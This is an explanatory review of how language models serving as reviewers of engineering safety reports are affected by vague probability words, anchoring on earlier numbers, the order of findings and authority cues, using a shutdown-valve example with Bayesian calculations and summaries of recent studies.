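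Many vocabularies are also too coarse for equipment that rarely fails. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "exceptionally unlikely" for anything from 0% to 1%, as Bodenberger and Thommes (2025) note in *Words or Numbers?*. On that scale, failure would be "exceptionally unlikely" for the old valve, the new valve and a valve that just met the target.

Newer models still interpret such words much as people do. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to assign probabilities to 11 expressions without context. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and usually gave similar but somewhat higher probabilities. The largest disagreement was over "possible", which averaged about 51% among models and 37% among people. Asking for an explanation made most individual models more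 consistent but increased the differences between models. Two model judges could therefore each interpret "a leak is possible" consistently and still give different estimates of the risk. The study didn't include "rare". A human-like interpretation is also wrong when a standard defines the word differently.

Models also choose such words when they summarise evidence. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models sets of 100 probability estimates for events such as catastrophic floods. The models had to pick one phrase for how likely the event was and another for how certain the prediction was. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 for matching its likelihood phrases to the order of the probabilities, but only 0.37 for certainty. No model scored above 0.40 for certainty under the main measure, although a different scoring method raised GPT-5.4 to 0.57.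 The lowest central probability was 5%, so GPT-5.4's high score for likelihood may not extend to failure rates below 1%.

The weakness on certainty is a problem for test reports, because the researchers varied certainty by changing a quantity that works like the number of trials in a test. If a model summarised both one failure in 250 trials and 40 in 10,000 as "failure is very unlikely, somewhat certain", a second model that read only the summaries could not tell which result had stronger evidence.

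A model's own verdict can be just as hard to interpret. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used human ratings to assign numbers to 115 expressions of uncertainty, then checked whether those numbers predicted when models' answers were correct. They often did, but for GPT-4o on a set of school mathematics problems the predictions were worse than chance. An engineer who reads a model's statement that "the valve is likely to meet the target" should therefore not assume a probability of about 72%, which is what people usually understand by "likely".

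## Anchoring on an earlier number

A report on the shutdown valve may contain several numbers besides the test results. The supplier may claim a failure rate of 0.1%, last year's review may have given the valve a risk rating of 3 out of 5, and the regulator may allow no more than one failure in 1,000 demands. Any of these could act as an anchor and shift a reader's estimate of the failure rate, but the shift is a mistake only if it is larger than the number justifies.

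An arbitrary number, such as one from a wheel of fortune, carries no information about the valve, so it should have no effect. The supplier's claim deserves some weight if it rests on trials that the report leaves out, though less than an independent estimate would. Last year's rating deserves weight if the valve and its working conditions are the same and the earlier reviewer had evidence that this year's reviewer lacks. The regulator's limit is a requirement, so it should affect the verdict but hardly change the estimate. If the test results stay the same but a model estimates a lower failure rate when the limit drops from 1% to 0.1%, the model is probably anchoring on the limit.

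### How far an informative number should pull

Bayes' rule, the standard method for combining earlier beliefs with new evidence, shows how much weight an informative number should get. A convenient version treats the earlier estimate as if it came from a test of its own. Suppose the earlier estimate of the failure rate is m and is worth n₀ trials, and the new test produced k failures in n trials. The combined estimate is

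(n₀m + k) / (n₀ + n)

The earlier estimate therefore gets a weight of w = n₀ / (n₀ + n), and the new result gets the rest. The table applies this to an earlier estimate of 1% and the valve's 4 failures in 1,000 trials.

| Source of the earlier 1% | Worth in trials | Weight | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wheel of fortune | 0 | 0% | 0.40% |
| An engineer's rough guess | 100 | 9% | 0.45% |
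| A test with 5 failures in 500 trials | 500 | 33% | 0.60% |
| A test with 20 failures in 2,000 trials | 2,000 | 67% | 0.80% |

The formula assumes that both estimates are of the same failure rate. If the 1% came from an older design, it should count as fewer trials than the old test contained. How many trials a guess should count as is also a matter of judgement, and 100 is only an example.

Psychologists measure anchoring with an anchoring index. They subtract the typical estimate after a low anchor from the typical estimate after a high one, then divide by the difference between the anchors. For a reviewer who follows the formula, the index equals w, which is about 0.09 for the engineer's guess. A model with an index of 0.4 on this report would be giving the guess as much weight as about 670 trials.

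### Anchors in general-knowledge questions

Most anchoring experiments on language models have used general-knowledge questions, which give the model no test data to weigh against the anchor. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 100 questions. In 60 of them, the model first said whether a quantity, such as the number of fjords in Norway, was higher or lower than an anchor, and then estimated it. In the other 40, an irrelevant number came before the question. For example, a model might read that a slot machine had stopped on 114 and then estimate the weight of a pelican.

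For the higher-or-lower questions, Huang and colleagues counted a model as anchored on a question if its answers after the two anchors differed significantly and the index was above 0.4. For the slot-machine questions, they required a significant difference between answers with and without the number, and an average change of more than 20%. The share of anchored questions ranged from 22% for Qwen3-235B in its reasoning mode to about 61% for a very small Qwen model. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was anchored on 25% and the conversational GPT-4o on 27%. With 100 questions, that difference is too small to show that reasoning helped.

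The stronger models were anchored less often by irrelevant numbers than by the numbers in higher-or-lower questions. GPT-4o was anchored on 37% of the higher-or-lower questions and 13% of the slot-machine ones, and Qwen3-235B on 33% and 5%. These models may have distinguished informative numbers from arbitrary ones to some extent, since someone who asks whether Norway has more than 2,500 fjords may have a reason for choosing that figure. However, the percentages for the two kinds of question come from different measures, and the one for irrelevant numbers ignores direction, so an answer that moved away from the slot machine's number could count as anchored.

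The average index for the higher-or-lower questions was 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.34 for GPT-4o, compared with roughly 0.4 to 0.6 in studies of people. Neither figure is a good prediction for the valve, because a model with little information about fjords has more reason to rely on the anchor than one given the results of 1,000 trials.

### How anchors change the probabilities of answers

*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) measured the probabilities of possible answers directly in six small open models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B. The questions were about the percentage of United Nations members in groups such as Asian or French-speaking countries. Each prompt first mentioned a number, for example one from a spinner, and asked whether the true percentage was higher or lower. Five questions used the anchors 10 and 65 and were then repeated with other pairs that were also 55 points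 apart, such as 15 and 70.

For each prompt, Valencia-Clavijo calculated the probability of every answer from 0% to 100% and used these to find the model's average answer. The higher anchor raised the average in 58 of 60 comparisons. The average rose by 12 to 36 percentage points in Gemma-2B and by 2 to 12 in Phi-2. In Llama-2-7B, the change ranged from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 53.

The original question about African countries was a positive control, a case where an effect was expected. The higher anchor raised the average answer in all six models, by 5 points in GPT-2 and 63 in Llama-2-7B. Valencia-Clavijo left this question out of the overall results because the famous experiment might have been in the models' training data.

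Some of the largest shifts look more like copying than adjustment. Llama-2-7B's average answer to the question about European Union members was 30.9% when the anchor was 30 and 84.2% when it was 85. These older models mostly continue text, and repeating a recent number is an easy way to continue it.

Valencia-Clavijo also tried to measure how much the anchor contributed to each answer's probability. The study divided the prompt into four parts: the opening scene, the comparison, the final question and the anchor. The first three can each be present or absent, which gives eight combinations. For each combination, Valencia-Clavijo calculated how much adding the anchor changed an answer's log probability, then averaged the eight changes. This average is called a Banzhaf value.

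The Banzhaf values did not always match the models' behaviour. In GPT-Neo-125M, the higher anchor raised the average answer in all ten comparisons outside the control, but it had a lower Banzhaf value than the smaller anchor in eight of them. This can happen because Valencia-Clavijo averaged the Banzhaf values over all 101 answers, and an anchor can make high answers more likely relative to low ones while reducing that average. The probability shifts are therefore better evidence of anchoring than the study's combined sensitivity score, which ranks GPT-Neo-125M last.

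### Tracing an anchor inside a model

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and researchers can alter the signals inside it to see which ones affect the answer. Huang and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that the anchor mattered mainly before the middle layers. They concluded that anchoring is a shallow effect, but they tested only one model, on ten questions they had chosen because the model was anchored on them.

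Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, examined four models from the Qwen and Llama families. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options, which included the correct answer and both anchors. A sentence about a slot machine supplied the anchor, and a control version replaced the number with a string of Xs. Their measure was the model's internal score for the correct option minus its score for the anchor. They then used a method called attribution patching to find the connections that carried the anchor's effect:

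1. They ran both versions of the prompt and recorded how the signal along each connection differed.
2. They calculated how strongly the measure would respond to a small change in each signal.
3. They multiplied the two results to estimate each connection's contribution, and ranked the connections.
4. To check the ranking, they ran the control prompt again, kept the signals in the top-ranked connections and replaced all the others with signals from the anchored run.

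If the top-ranked connections carry the anchor's effect, the model in the last step should behave almost as it does without the anchor. Keeping the top 5% of connections preserved at least 68% of the difference between the control and anchored runs in seven of eight tests, and 41% in the other. Random sets of the same size preserved almost none of it. Ranking connections worked much better than ranking whole components, so anchoring does not seem to come from a few isolated biased components.

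About two thirds of the top connections for low anchors were also top connections for high ones. The most important connections were in the early layers of the Llama models but in the middle and later layers of the Qwen models, so Huang and colleagues' conclusion about shallow layers does not hold for every model. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, also changed which connections mattered. For low anchors, the top 5% of connections preserved 92% of the difference in the base Qwen model when Owusu and colleagues used that model's own ranking, but only 29% when they used the ranking from the instruction-tuned version.

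The study traces the effect of irrelevant numbers to certain connections in the model, using one kind of multiple-choice question. It does not show whether those connections also carry numbers that the model should use, such as a failure count or a safety limit. If they do, blocking them to reduce anchoring could make the model worse at reading a test report.

Confidence may help explain when a model resists an anchor. According to Owusu and colleagues, the earlier paper *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-training in Language Models* (Owusu and Feldman, 2026) found that models could resist anchors when they were confidently wrong, while models with low confidence remained susceptible even when they were accurate. An engineer therefore can't take resistance to an anchor as a sign that the model's estimate is right. The finding also suggests that a draft number may influence a model's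 estimate more for a new type of equipment, about which the model has little information, than for a familiar one.

### Model judges that see an earlier score

A reviewer often sees an earlier judgement of the same item. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, by Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), tested this situation with eight model judges. The judges scored 20 texts from 0 to 5, and a score of at least 4 counted as acceptance. In one condition, the prompt said that the text was a revision and gave a "prior score". The researchers had drawn that score at random from below 4, but the judges could not know this.

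The added information lowered the average rating in seven of the eight models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average rating fell by 0.71 points and its acceptance rate by 22 percentage points. For GPT-4.1, the rating fell by 0.41 points and the acceptance rate by 14 percentage points. Llama-3.3-70B's rating fell by only 0.03 points. The average effect was smallest in code review, the task closest to engineering, where ratings fell by 0.05 points, compared with about 0.3 for the other three tasks.

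Some influence from the earlier score would be reasonable, because a score that appears genuine is evidence of the text's quality. On one summary, GPT-4.1's average rating fell from 4.25 to 3.82. The rating was about 0.27 higher for each extra point in the earlier score, which is close to what a reader would do by giving that score a quarter of the weight. On a piece of creative writing, however, the first digit of GPT-4.1's rating changed from usually 5 to almost always 4, whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9, though a sensible reader would treat those scores very differently. The model may have been responding to the sign that someone had already rejected the text, which would not be anchoring on a number.

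Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 marketing messages that people had labelled as compliant, drifting from the rules or prohibited. An older model had labelled 222 of them wrongly and 219 correctly. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of the older model's errors when it judged the messages without seeing a label, but only 11.3% when it saw the wrong label. On the 219 messages that the older model had labelled correctly, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5% when the researchers showed it a wrong label.

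The second result is more worrying for safety. All 219 messages were drifting or prohibited, so most of the wrong labels must have been too lenient. The scoring experiment shows that a low earlier score can make a judge harsher. Every earlier score was below the acceptance mark, so the experiment could not test whether a high one would make a judge approve something unsafe.

An earlier score can also improve a model's judgement. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave model judges a sample answer with a score attached and asked them to rate a different answer from 1 to 5. When the sample had a score between 1 and 4, three of the five judges tended to give similar scores. Adding a sample with full marks changed 35% to 49% of the ratings, yet these ratings generally agreed best with those of human raters. The full-mark sample influenced the judges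 partly by showing them what a good answer looked like, which was useful information. A changed score is therefore not enough to show that an anchor did harm.

A number in the prompt can also affect how many problems a model reports. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, asked six models to find grammatical errors in 123 passages, using prompts that understated or overstated the true number of errors by two. With the higher number, the GPT and Claude models reported an average of 3.3 to 3.7 more errors than with the lower one, nearly the full difference of four. The two Gemini models reported only 0.1 to 0.2 more. When told to expect six errors in a passage that had four, GPT-4o reported one real error and five unsupported ones.

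Yang's prompts said that the text had "exactly" the given number of errors, so the models may have been following instructions rather than anchoring on the number. Either way, an engineer in a safety review who asks a model to find "the two weaknesses" in an assurance case may get only two, even if there are five.

### Draft scores in a failure-mode table

Engineers often record risks in a table that someone has already partly filled in. In a failure mode and effects analysis, they list the ways each component could fail, along with the causes and effects. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) describes how they then score each failure for how severe it is, how likely it is to occur and how hard it is to detect, and multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number.

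No published study seems to have tested whether draft scores in such a table anchor a language model, so applying these findings here is an inference. The closest evidence comes from the work on model judges, which also saw an earlier score for the item they were rating. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review of AI tools for these tables, describes language models' estimates of the three scores as inconsistent. A draft could make those estimates more consistent without making them more accurate, and the model's agreement with the draft would then look like independent confirmation.

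A risk priority number is the product of three scores, so small shifts in the scores can change it substantially. Suppose a model that saw no draft would give a stuck valve 9 for severity, 5 for occurrence and 6 for detection on scales from 1 to 10, for a risk priority number of 270. The draft has scores of 9, 2 and 4, which give 72. If seeing the draft lowers the model's occurrence and detection scores by one point each, the result is 9 × 4 × 5, or 180. A company that requires a redesign above 200 would then leave the valve as it is.

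A risk matrix, which sorts hazards by likelihood and severity, has few, broad categories, so a weak anchor might leave a hazard's category unchanged. A stronger one could move the hazard from "unacceptable" to "tolerable" in a single step. Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiment with wrong labels is a better comparison here than their experiment with numerical scores.

The weight a draft score deserves depends on its source. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026) includes a table of scores for proton therapy, a form of radiotherapy. The scores come from experts at several treatment centres, and the report warns against reading them as estimates of how often failures happen. Such a consensus deserves some weight, but a reviewer can't convert it directly into a number of trials. A score copied from an old project's template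 may deserve almost no weight.

Researchers could test this by giving a model the valve's 1,000 trial results and a scale that defines each occurrence score by a range of failure rates. The draft score would be 2 in some prompts, 8 in others and blank in the rest. Because the scale and the trial results determine the right score, any movement towards the draft would be an error. In a second set of prompts, the researchers would leave out the trial results and say that the draft came either from an expert panel or from an unrelated template. The model's score should then be closer to the draft when the draft is attributed to the panel.

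## The order in which findings appear

Suppose the valve's 1,000 trials came from two laboratories, which each tested identical valves 500 times in the same month. One laboratory saw no failures and the other saw four. The report has to describe one result first, but the order gives no information about the valve, so a reviewer should reach the same verdict either way.

Bayes' rule shows why. Suppose a reviewer considers two failure rates equally likely for the valve: once in 1,000 demands, which meets the requirement, and four times in 1,000, which does not. A test of 500 trials with no failures is about 4.5 times as likely if the valve meets the requirement. Four failures in 500 trials are about 58 times as likely if it does not. The reviewer multiplies the odds that the valve is adequate by 4.5 for the clean test and divides them by 58 for the test with four failures.

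| Order of the results | Probability at the start | After one result | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures, then four | 50% | 82% | 7% |
| Four failures, then none | 50% | 2% | 7% |

The two orders give very different probabilities halfway through but the same one at the end, because multiplying and dividing by the same numbers gives the same answer in any order. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) calls this property path independence.

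The order in which tests were run matters if the system may have changed between them. Suppose a valve had no failures in its first 500 trials and four in its next 500. If the failure rate were constant, all four failures would fall in the second half only about 6% of the time, so the valve may be wearing out. If all four had come in the first half, an engineer might have found and repaired the fault. In both cases the latest results should count for more because they are more recent, wherever they appear in the report.

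### Primacy and recency

Primacy means giving more weight to findings that appear early, and recency means giving more weight to those that appear late. Primacy resembles anchoring, except that the early item is a finding and not just a number. Both effects differ from a preference for whichever of two options is listed first.

People sometimes give more weight to what they learn first and sometimes to what they learn last. *On Psychology of AI* (2025) describes a 1946 experiment in which the psychologist Solomon Asch gave participants a list of words describing a person. The early words affected their impressions more than the late ones. Biswas and colleagues cite more recent work in which people gave the latest outcome the most weight.

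Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn's 1992 belief-adjustment model allows for either effect. In this model, a person adjusts their belief part of the way towards each new finding. Suppose a reader starts by rating the valve at 50 out of 100, the clean test suggests a rating of 90, and the test with failures suggests 10. A reader who moves halfway each time shows recency, going from 50 to 70 to 40 if the clean test comes first and from 50 to 30 to 60 if it comes last. A reader who moves halfway for the first result but only a fifth of the way for the second shows primacy, ending at 58 if the clean test comes first and 42 if it comes last. Bayes' rule avoids both effects because a result changes the odds by the same factor whatever the reader believed beforehand.

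### One strong finding among ten

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, tested the effect of position while holding the length of the text constant. They gave models a biological hypothesis, such as that a drug lowers the activity of a gene in a certain type of cancer cell, along with ten experimental results. One result strongly supported the hypothesis and the other nine were neutral filler. The strong result came first, fourth, seventh or tenth, while the filler stayed in the same order. Each time, they asked for the probability that the hypothesis was true. They tested 256 hypotheses in each of three areas of biology.

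The researchers measured belief in decibans, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds. An increase of one deciban multiplies the odds by about 1.26, enough to raise a probability of 50% to 56%. The table shows how much higher a model's belief was when the strong result came first than when it came later.

| Model | Difference in decibans |
|---|---|
| Ibis0 (classifier) | +1.01 |
| Qwen3-30B without reasoning | +0.69 |
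| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | +0.20 |
| Ibis0 without reasoning | +0.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 |
| Ibis0 with reasoning | −0.27 |

Four of the seven models gave more weight to earlier findings (primacy), two gave more weight to later ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol showed no clear effect. Ibis0 is a set of models that Igoe and colleagues trained from Qwen3 to give accurate probabilities. Its classifier version, which outputs a probability directly instead of writing it as text, made the most accurate forecasts in the study but was also the most affected by the order of findings. Reasoning reduced the advantage of the first position by about half a deciban in both Qwen3 and Ibis0.

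The effects are small and would change a verdict only if the model was already close to its threshold. However, the neutral filler contained no evidence against the strong result, whereas the findings in a safety report often conflict.

### Two reports that disagree

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, found much larger effects when findings conflicted. They gave 13 models fictional scenarios in which two observers disagreed about a fact, such as where an object was, and asked which account the evidence supported. They varied the order of the accounts separately from the time of each observation, which was 08:00 or 12:00. The later observation was more relevant because the question was about the situation at 14:00.

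The table shows how many percentage points more often a model chose an account when it appeared first, and how many more when it described the later event. It covers the main set of 300 scenarios and leaves out two small Qwen models that often failed to give a valid answer.

| Model | Effect of appearing first | Effect of describing the later event |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-14B | +39.4 | +17.0 |
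| Qwen3.5-9B | +20.8 | +32.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | +14.0 | +27.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | +5.7 | +58.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +1.0 | +87.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −0.2 | +99.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −2.3 | +25.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −8.2 | +44.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | −13.8 | +68.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | −28.1 | +69.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −43.7 | +52.3 |

A positive number in the middle column indicates primacy and a negative one recency. GPT-6 Sol came closest to the ideal, since it almost always followed the later event and ignored the order of the text. Kimi-K2.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 also showed little or no order effect. Qwen3.5-27B responded strongly to both the time of the event and its place in the text. If a report lists tests by date, an engineer could easily assume that this model favours the last result only because it is recent, when the model also favours it because of its position.

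The direction of the effect is hard to predict from a model's family. Qwen3.5-9B showed primacy and Qwen3.5-27B showed recency, although they belong to the same generation.

These effects are probably larger than Igoe and colleagues' partly because the models had to choose between two conflicting accounts, so a slight preference could decide the answer. When Zhang, Jiang and Lu added a trusted record that settled the question, nine of the 11 models in the table chose correctly at least 98% of the time, and the other two at least 96%. Order may therefore matter little when a report gives the valve's failure count and limit, because those numbers settle whether the trials show that the valve meets the limit. Order could matter more for a question those numbers don't settle, such as whether a repair has fixed the cause of the failures.

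Two other studies of conflicting evidence found opposite order effects. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models of up to 14 billion parameters a written summary and a series of numerical readings about the same fictional risk. The two supported opposite answers, only one of them correct. Accuracy was generally higher when the correct source came last, which indicates a recency effect. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found a form of primacy. Models read a balanced set of documents for and against something they already believed, and stayed closer to that belief when the supporting documents came first.

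### Findings that arrive in stages

Reviewers often receive evidence in stages and may form a view before they have all of it. In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) asked language models to infer a curve from a few points, much as an engineer might estimate a valve's leakage at untested pressures from a few measurements. They revealed the same points in different orders and compared the models with a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for estimating a curve and its uncertainty. Its final estimate depends only on which points it has received, not on their order.

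The Gaussian process became steadily more confident and reached the same final state regardless of the order of the data points. The language models' confidence fell and then recovered, and their final predictions could depend on the order. When the least informative points came first, the models stayed confident for longer without revising their predictions much. A point that contradicted the others did more lasting damage to accuracy when it came late. The models answered without step-by-step reasoning, so these results may not apply to reasoning models.

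Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, gave six models evidence from historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The models received the evidence in three rounds and decided after each whether to convict. The evidence most favourable to the prosecution came first in one condition and last in the other. After one round, GPT-5, prompted to follow Bayes' rule, convicted 87% of the time in the prosecution-first condition and 22% in the defence-first condition. The model had read different evidence in the two conditions by then, so this gap is not an order effect. The same is true of the gap between 82% and 2% halfway through the valve example.

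Only the third round can show an order effect, because only then have both conditions covered all the evidence. Cheng and colleagues report higher conviction rates in the prosecution-first condition for all the models, and interpret this as primacy, meaning that early evidence has the most influence. They also report that conviction rates fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence. But conviction rates would also fall if a model averaged each new item into a running estimate of guilt, or if it updated correctly and the later evidence favoured the defence. The study is therefore stronger evidence for an order effect than for primacy.

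Order can also change what evidence exists. In *Ask WhAI*, Moore, Kim and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to simulate doctors examining a child who had developed severe psychiatric symptoms soon after an infection. They ran each of the six possible orders of a neurologist, a psychiatrist and a rheumatologist three times, and asked the simulated paediatrician at intervals whether the infection was the cause. The rheumatologist, who was the most open to that explanation, had the most influence when they saw the child early. But each specialist could request tests, and later doctors saw the results, so a different order could produce different evidence. Similarly, in a safety review, if the first reviewer suspects the valve's seal, the supplier may run tests that a less suspicious reviewer would not have requested.

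### A summary at the front and failures in an appendix

None of these experiments used a safety report, but the structure of many such reports could produce order effects. Suppose a 500-page report on the valve opens with a summary saying that it "performed reliably in testing" and lists the four failures in an appendix at the end. A model with a primacy effect might give the summary too much weight and be too lenient. A model with a recency effect might give more weight to the appendix, particularly if the engineer's question comes straight after it. Moving the failures to the front would make the first model stricter but could make the second more lenient.

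The format of the evidence could also matter. In Carletti and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3 models favoured numbers over text wherever the numbers appeared, while Llama and Mistral models relied more on text. A Qwen3 model might therefore judge a report more strictly than a Llama or Mistral model would if the report's summary is in words and its failures are in a table.

Moving the failures from page 1 to page 480 changes the order and also buries them in a long text, where a model might miss them. Models tend to retrieve information less well from the middle of a text than from its beginning or end, which researchers call being "lost in the middle". *Lost in the Middle* (2025) traces part of the beginning's advantage to the design of models that process text in one direction. A model without that restriction, trained on the same list-recall task, was about equally likely to start its recall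 from any point. These results concern recall, and a model can recall a finding without giving it much weight. In tests by Zhang, Jiang and Lu, for example, Qwen3.8-27B could almost always identify which of two sources had the better record, but swapping the records never changed which account it chose.

Length can also change the size of an order effect. When Zhang, Jiang and Lu added irrelevant material to the end of their prompts, the order effect fell from 41.8 to 16.0 percentage points in Qwen3.5-27B and from 26.7 to 11.7 in Qwen3.6-27B, but rose in Qwen3.5-9B. An order effect measured on a one-page report could therefore be much larger or smaller on a 500-page one.

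Researchers could separate the effects of order, length and burial by testing several versions of the valve report. To test order, they would put the clean test and the test with failures next to each other and swap them. To test length, they would repeat the swap with the same irrelevant pages added to the end of both versions. To test burial, they would keep the clean test first and the total length fixed, but move some of the irrelevant pages so that they surrounded the failures. They would also ask the model, in a separate conversation for each version, how many times the valve failed. If it answered "four" each time but its verdict still changed, it would have found the failures but given them less weight in some versions, whereas an answer of "none" would mean it had missed them.

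## Confident language and institutional endorsement

The summary of a safety report may describe a valve as "independently validated to the highest standards". That phrase contains no test results, but it could still make a reader think better of the valve. Sentences of this kind can do four things:

| Function | Example |
|---|---|
| Name a source | "A national laboratory examined the valve." |
| Express confidence | "The valve is unquestionably reliable." |
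| Announce a verdict | "The valve passed its review." |
| Report evidence | "The laboratory ran 3,000 more trials, with no failures." |

Describing a system as "independently validated to the highest standards" adds no test data. "Independently" implies a source, "validated" gives a verdict, and "to the highest standards" expresses confidence. Wording that indicates who endorses a claim, without adding evidence for it, is called an authority cue. However, a source's record can itself be evidence. If a laboratory has rarely approved a faulty valve, its approval of a new one is informative.

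### How much an endorsement should count

Following an endorsement can be rational, because experts are often right and nobody can check everything. Bayes' rule shows how far this defence goes. On reading an endorsement, a reviewer should multiply the odds that the valve is adequate by

P(endorsement if adequate) / P(endorsement if inadequate)

In the example of the two laboratories, 4 failures in 1,000 trials left a 7% probability that the valve met its requirement. The table shows what that probability becomes after an endorsement from three imaginary institutes.

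| Institute | Endorses adequate valves | Endorses inadequate valves | Ratio | Probability that the valve is adequate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 90% | 5% | 18 | 58% |
| Moderate | 90% | 30% | 3 | 19% |
| Lenient | 95% | 85% | 1.1 | 8% |

Even the strict institute's endorsement does not settle whether the valve is adequate. An endorsement would raise the probability that it is adequate to 95% only if the institute were about 240 times as likely to endorse an adequate valve as an inadequate one. If the institute read only the same 1,000 results as the reviewer, this ratio is 1 and the endorsement should not change the reviewer's estimate.

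Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, compared language models with this kind of calculation. They gave three small reasoning models (2 to 4 billion parameters) four-option exam questions and added that a professor, a friend or a dog thought a particular answer was right. The professor had the most influence, and the friend and the dog had about as much as each other. In the Qwen and Gemma models, even the dog's opinion typically multiplied the odds of the suggested answer by seven or more, which would raise an answer's probability from 25% to about 70% or higher.

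The researchers then told these two models how often the source was right. If a source is right with probability r and otherwise picks a wrong answer at random, the correct multiplier is 3r / (1 − r). This equals 1 when r is 25%, because such a source is only guessing. It grows 361-fold as r rises from 5% to 95%, but the models' actual multipliers grew only about 4-fold in Qwen and 1.5-fold in Gemma. Both models still moved towards the suggested answer when the stated accuracy was 25%, or even zero.

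These two models therefore gave unreliable sources too much weight and responded too little to differences in reliability. Guo and colleagues offer a possible explanation. When they rewarded a tiny artificial model for following hints from both an informative source and an uninformative one, it learned to follow both. They did not show that this happened when Qwen or Gemma were trained, and larger models may make better use of a source's record.

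### Students, experts and other labels

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, varied the endorser's expertise across four levels. They tested 11 open models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on one set of exam questions in mathematics, one in law and two in medicine. They followed each question with a line saying that a particular person thought one of the answers was right, without giving reasons. Endorsements from higher-ranked people generally had more influence, whether the endorsed answer was right or wrong. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for a small version of DeepSeek-R1 on one of the medical sets. Without an endorsement, the model answered 54.3% of the questions correctly.

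| Endorser | Endorses the right answer | Endorses a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 | −1.9 |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 | −3.3 |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 | −9.3 |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 | −35.6 |

A physician's wrong endorsement also made the model more confident in its answers. Following the physician still raises accuracy if physicians are right on more than about 48% of such questions, because the gain from a right endorsement is slightly larger than the loss from a wrong one. A real physician may well be right more often than that. But accuracy is a poor guide for a safety authority, because approving a dangerous valve usually does more harm than rejecting a good one.

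The study by Mammen and colleagues is a weak test of how endorsements affect models that can work out the answer, because it read the probabilities of the answer options directly and did not let the models write out their reasoning. This version of DeepSeek-R1 got only 27.6% of the mathematics questions right without an endorsement, and relying on a professor's endorsement is reasonable when a model is close to guessing. The effect of rank may also depend on the set-up. *When Truth Is Overridden*, a study cited by Guo and colleagues, found little effect from describing a source as an expert.

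Labels describing a text's source can also influence which of two texts a model prefers. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash by having them pick the better text in 100 pairs of explanations and 100 pairs of stories. GPT-4o picked the first explanation 62% of the time when the labels attributed it to an expert and the other to an unknown source, but 44% of the time with the labels swapped. The difference was smaller when the labels were a human and an unknown source, at 54% against 47%, and could be chance with only 100 pairs. Neither model ever mentioned the labels in its stated reasons.

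Labels affected GPT-4o more when they gave a date. The model chose the first explanation 72% of the time when the labels dated it to 2025 and the other to 1950, and 42% of the time when the dates were reversed. A reader might reasonably distrust a technical explanation from 1950 if the two did not otherwise differ. A safety reviewer has less need to rely on the date, because they can check which standard the tests followed.

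Some facts about a source, such as the author's nationality, deserve no weight. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models rate how much they agreed with 4,800 statements on social and political topics. Each model rated every statement under ten descriptions of its source, for a total of 192,000 ratings. Saying that the author was "a person from China" lowered average agreement in all four models. DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, had the largest drop, about 6 points overall and about 24 points on international relations.

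In one case, DeepSeek's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% to 0% when the statement was attributed to "a person from China" instead of "a person". The model's stated reason was that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle. It had judged whether the opinion suited the speaker, and a count of valve failures can't be judged that way. A Chinese laboratory's test results may therefore not be marked down in the same way, but an authority that reviews suppliers from several countries could easily check by changing only the laboratory's stated location.

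### Learned facts and hearsay

The same information can appear as a fact or as something a person said. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) tested this difference using everyday scenes from image captions. Models estimated the probability of a statement about a scene before and after reading another sentence that made the statement more or less likely. The added sentence began with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

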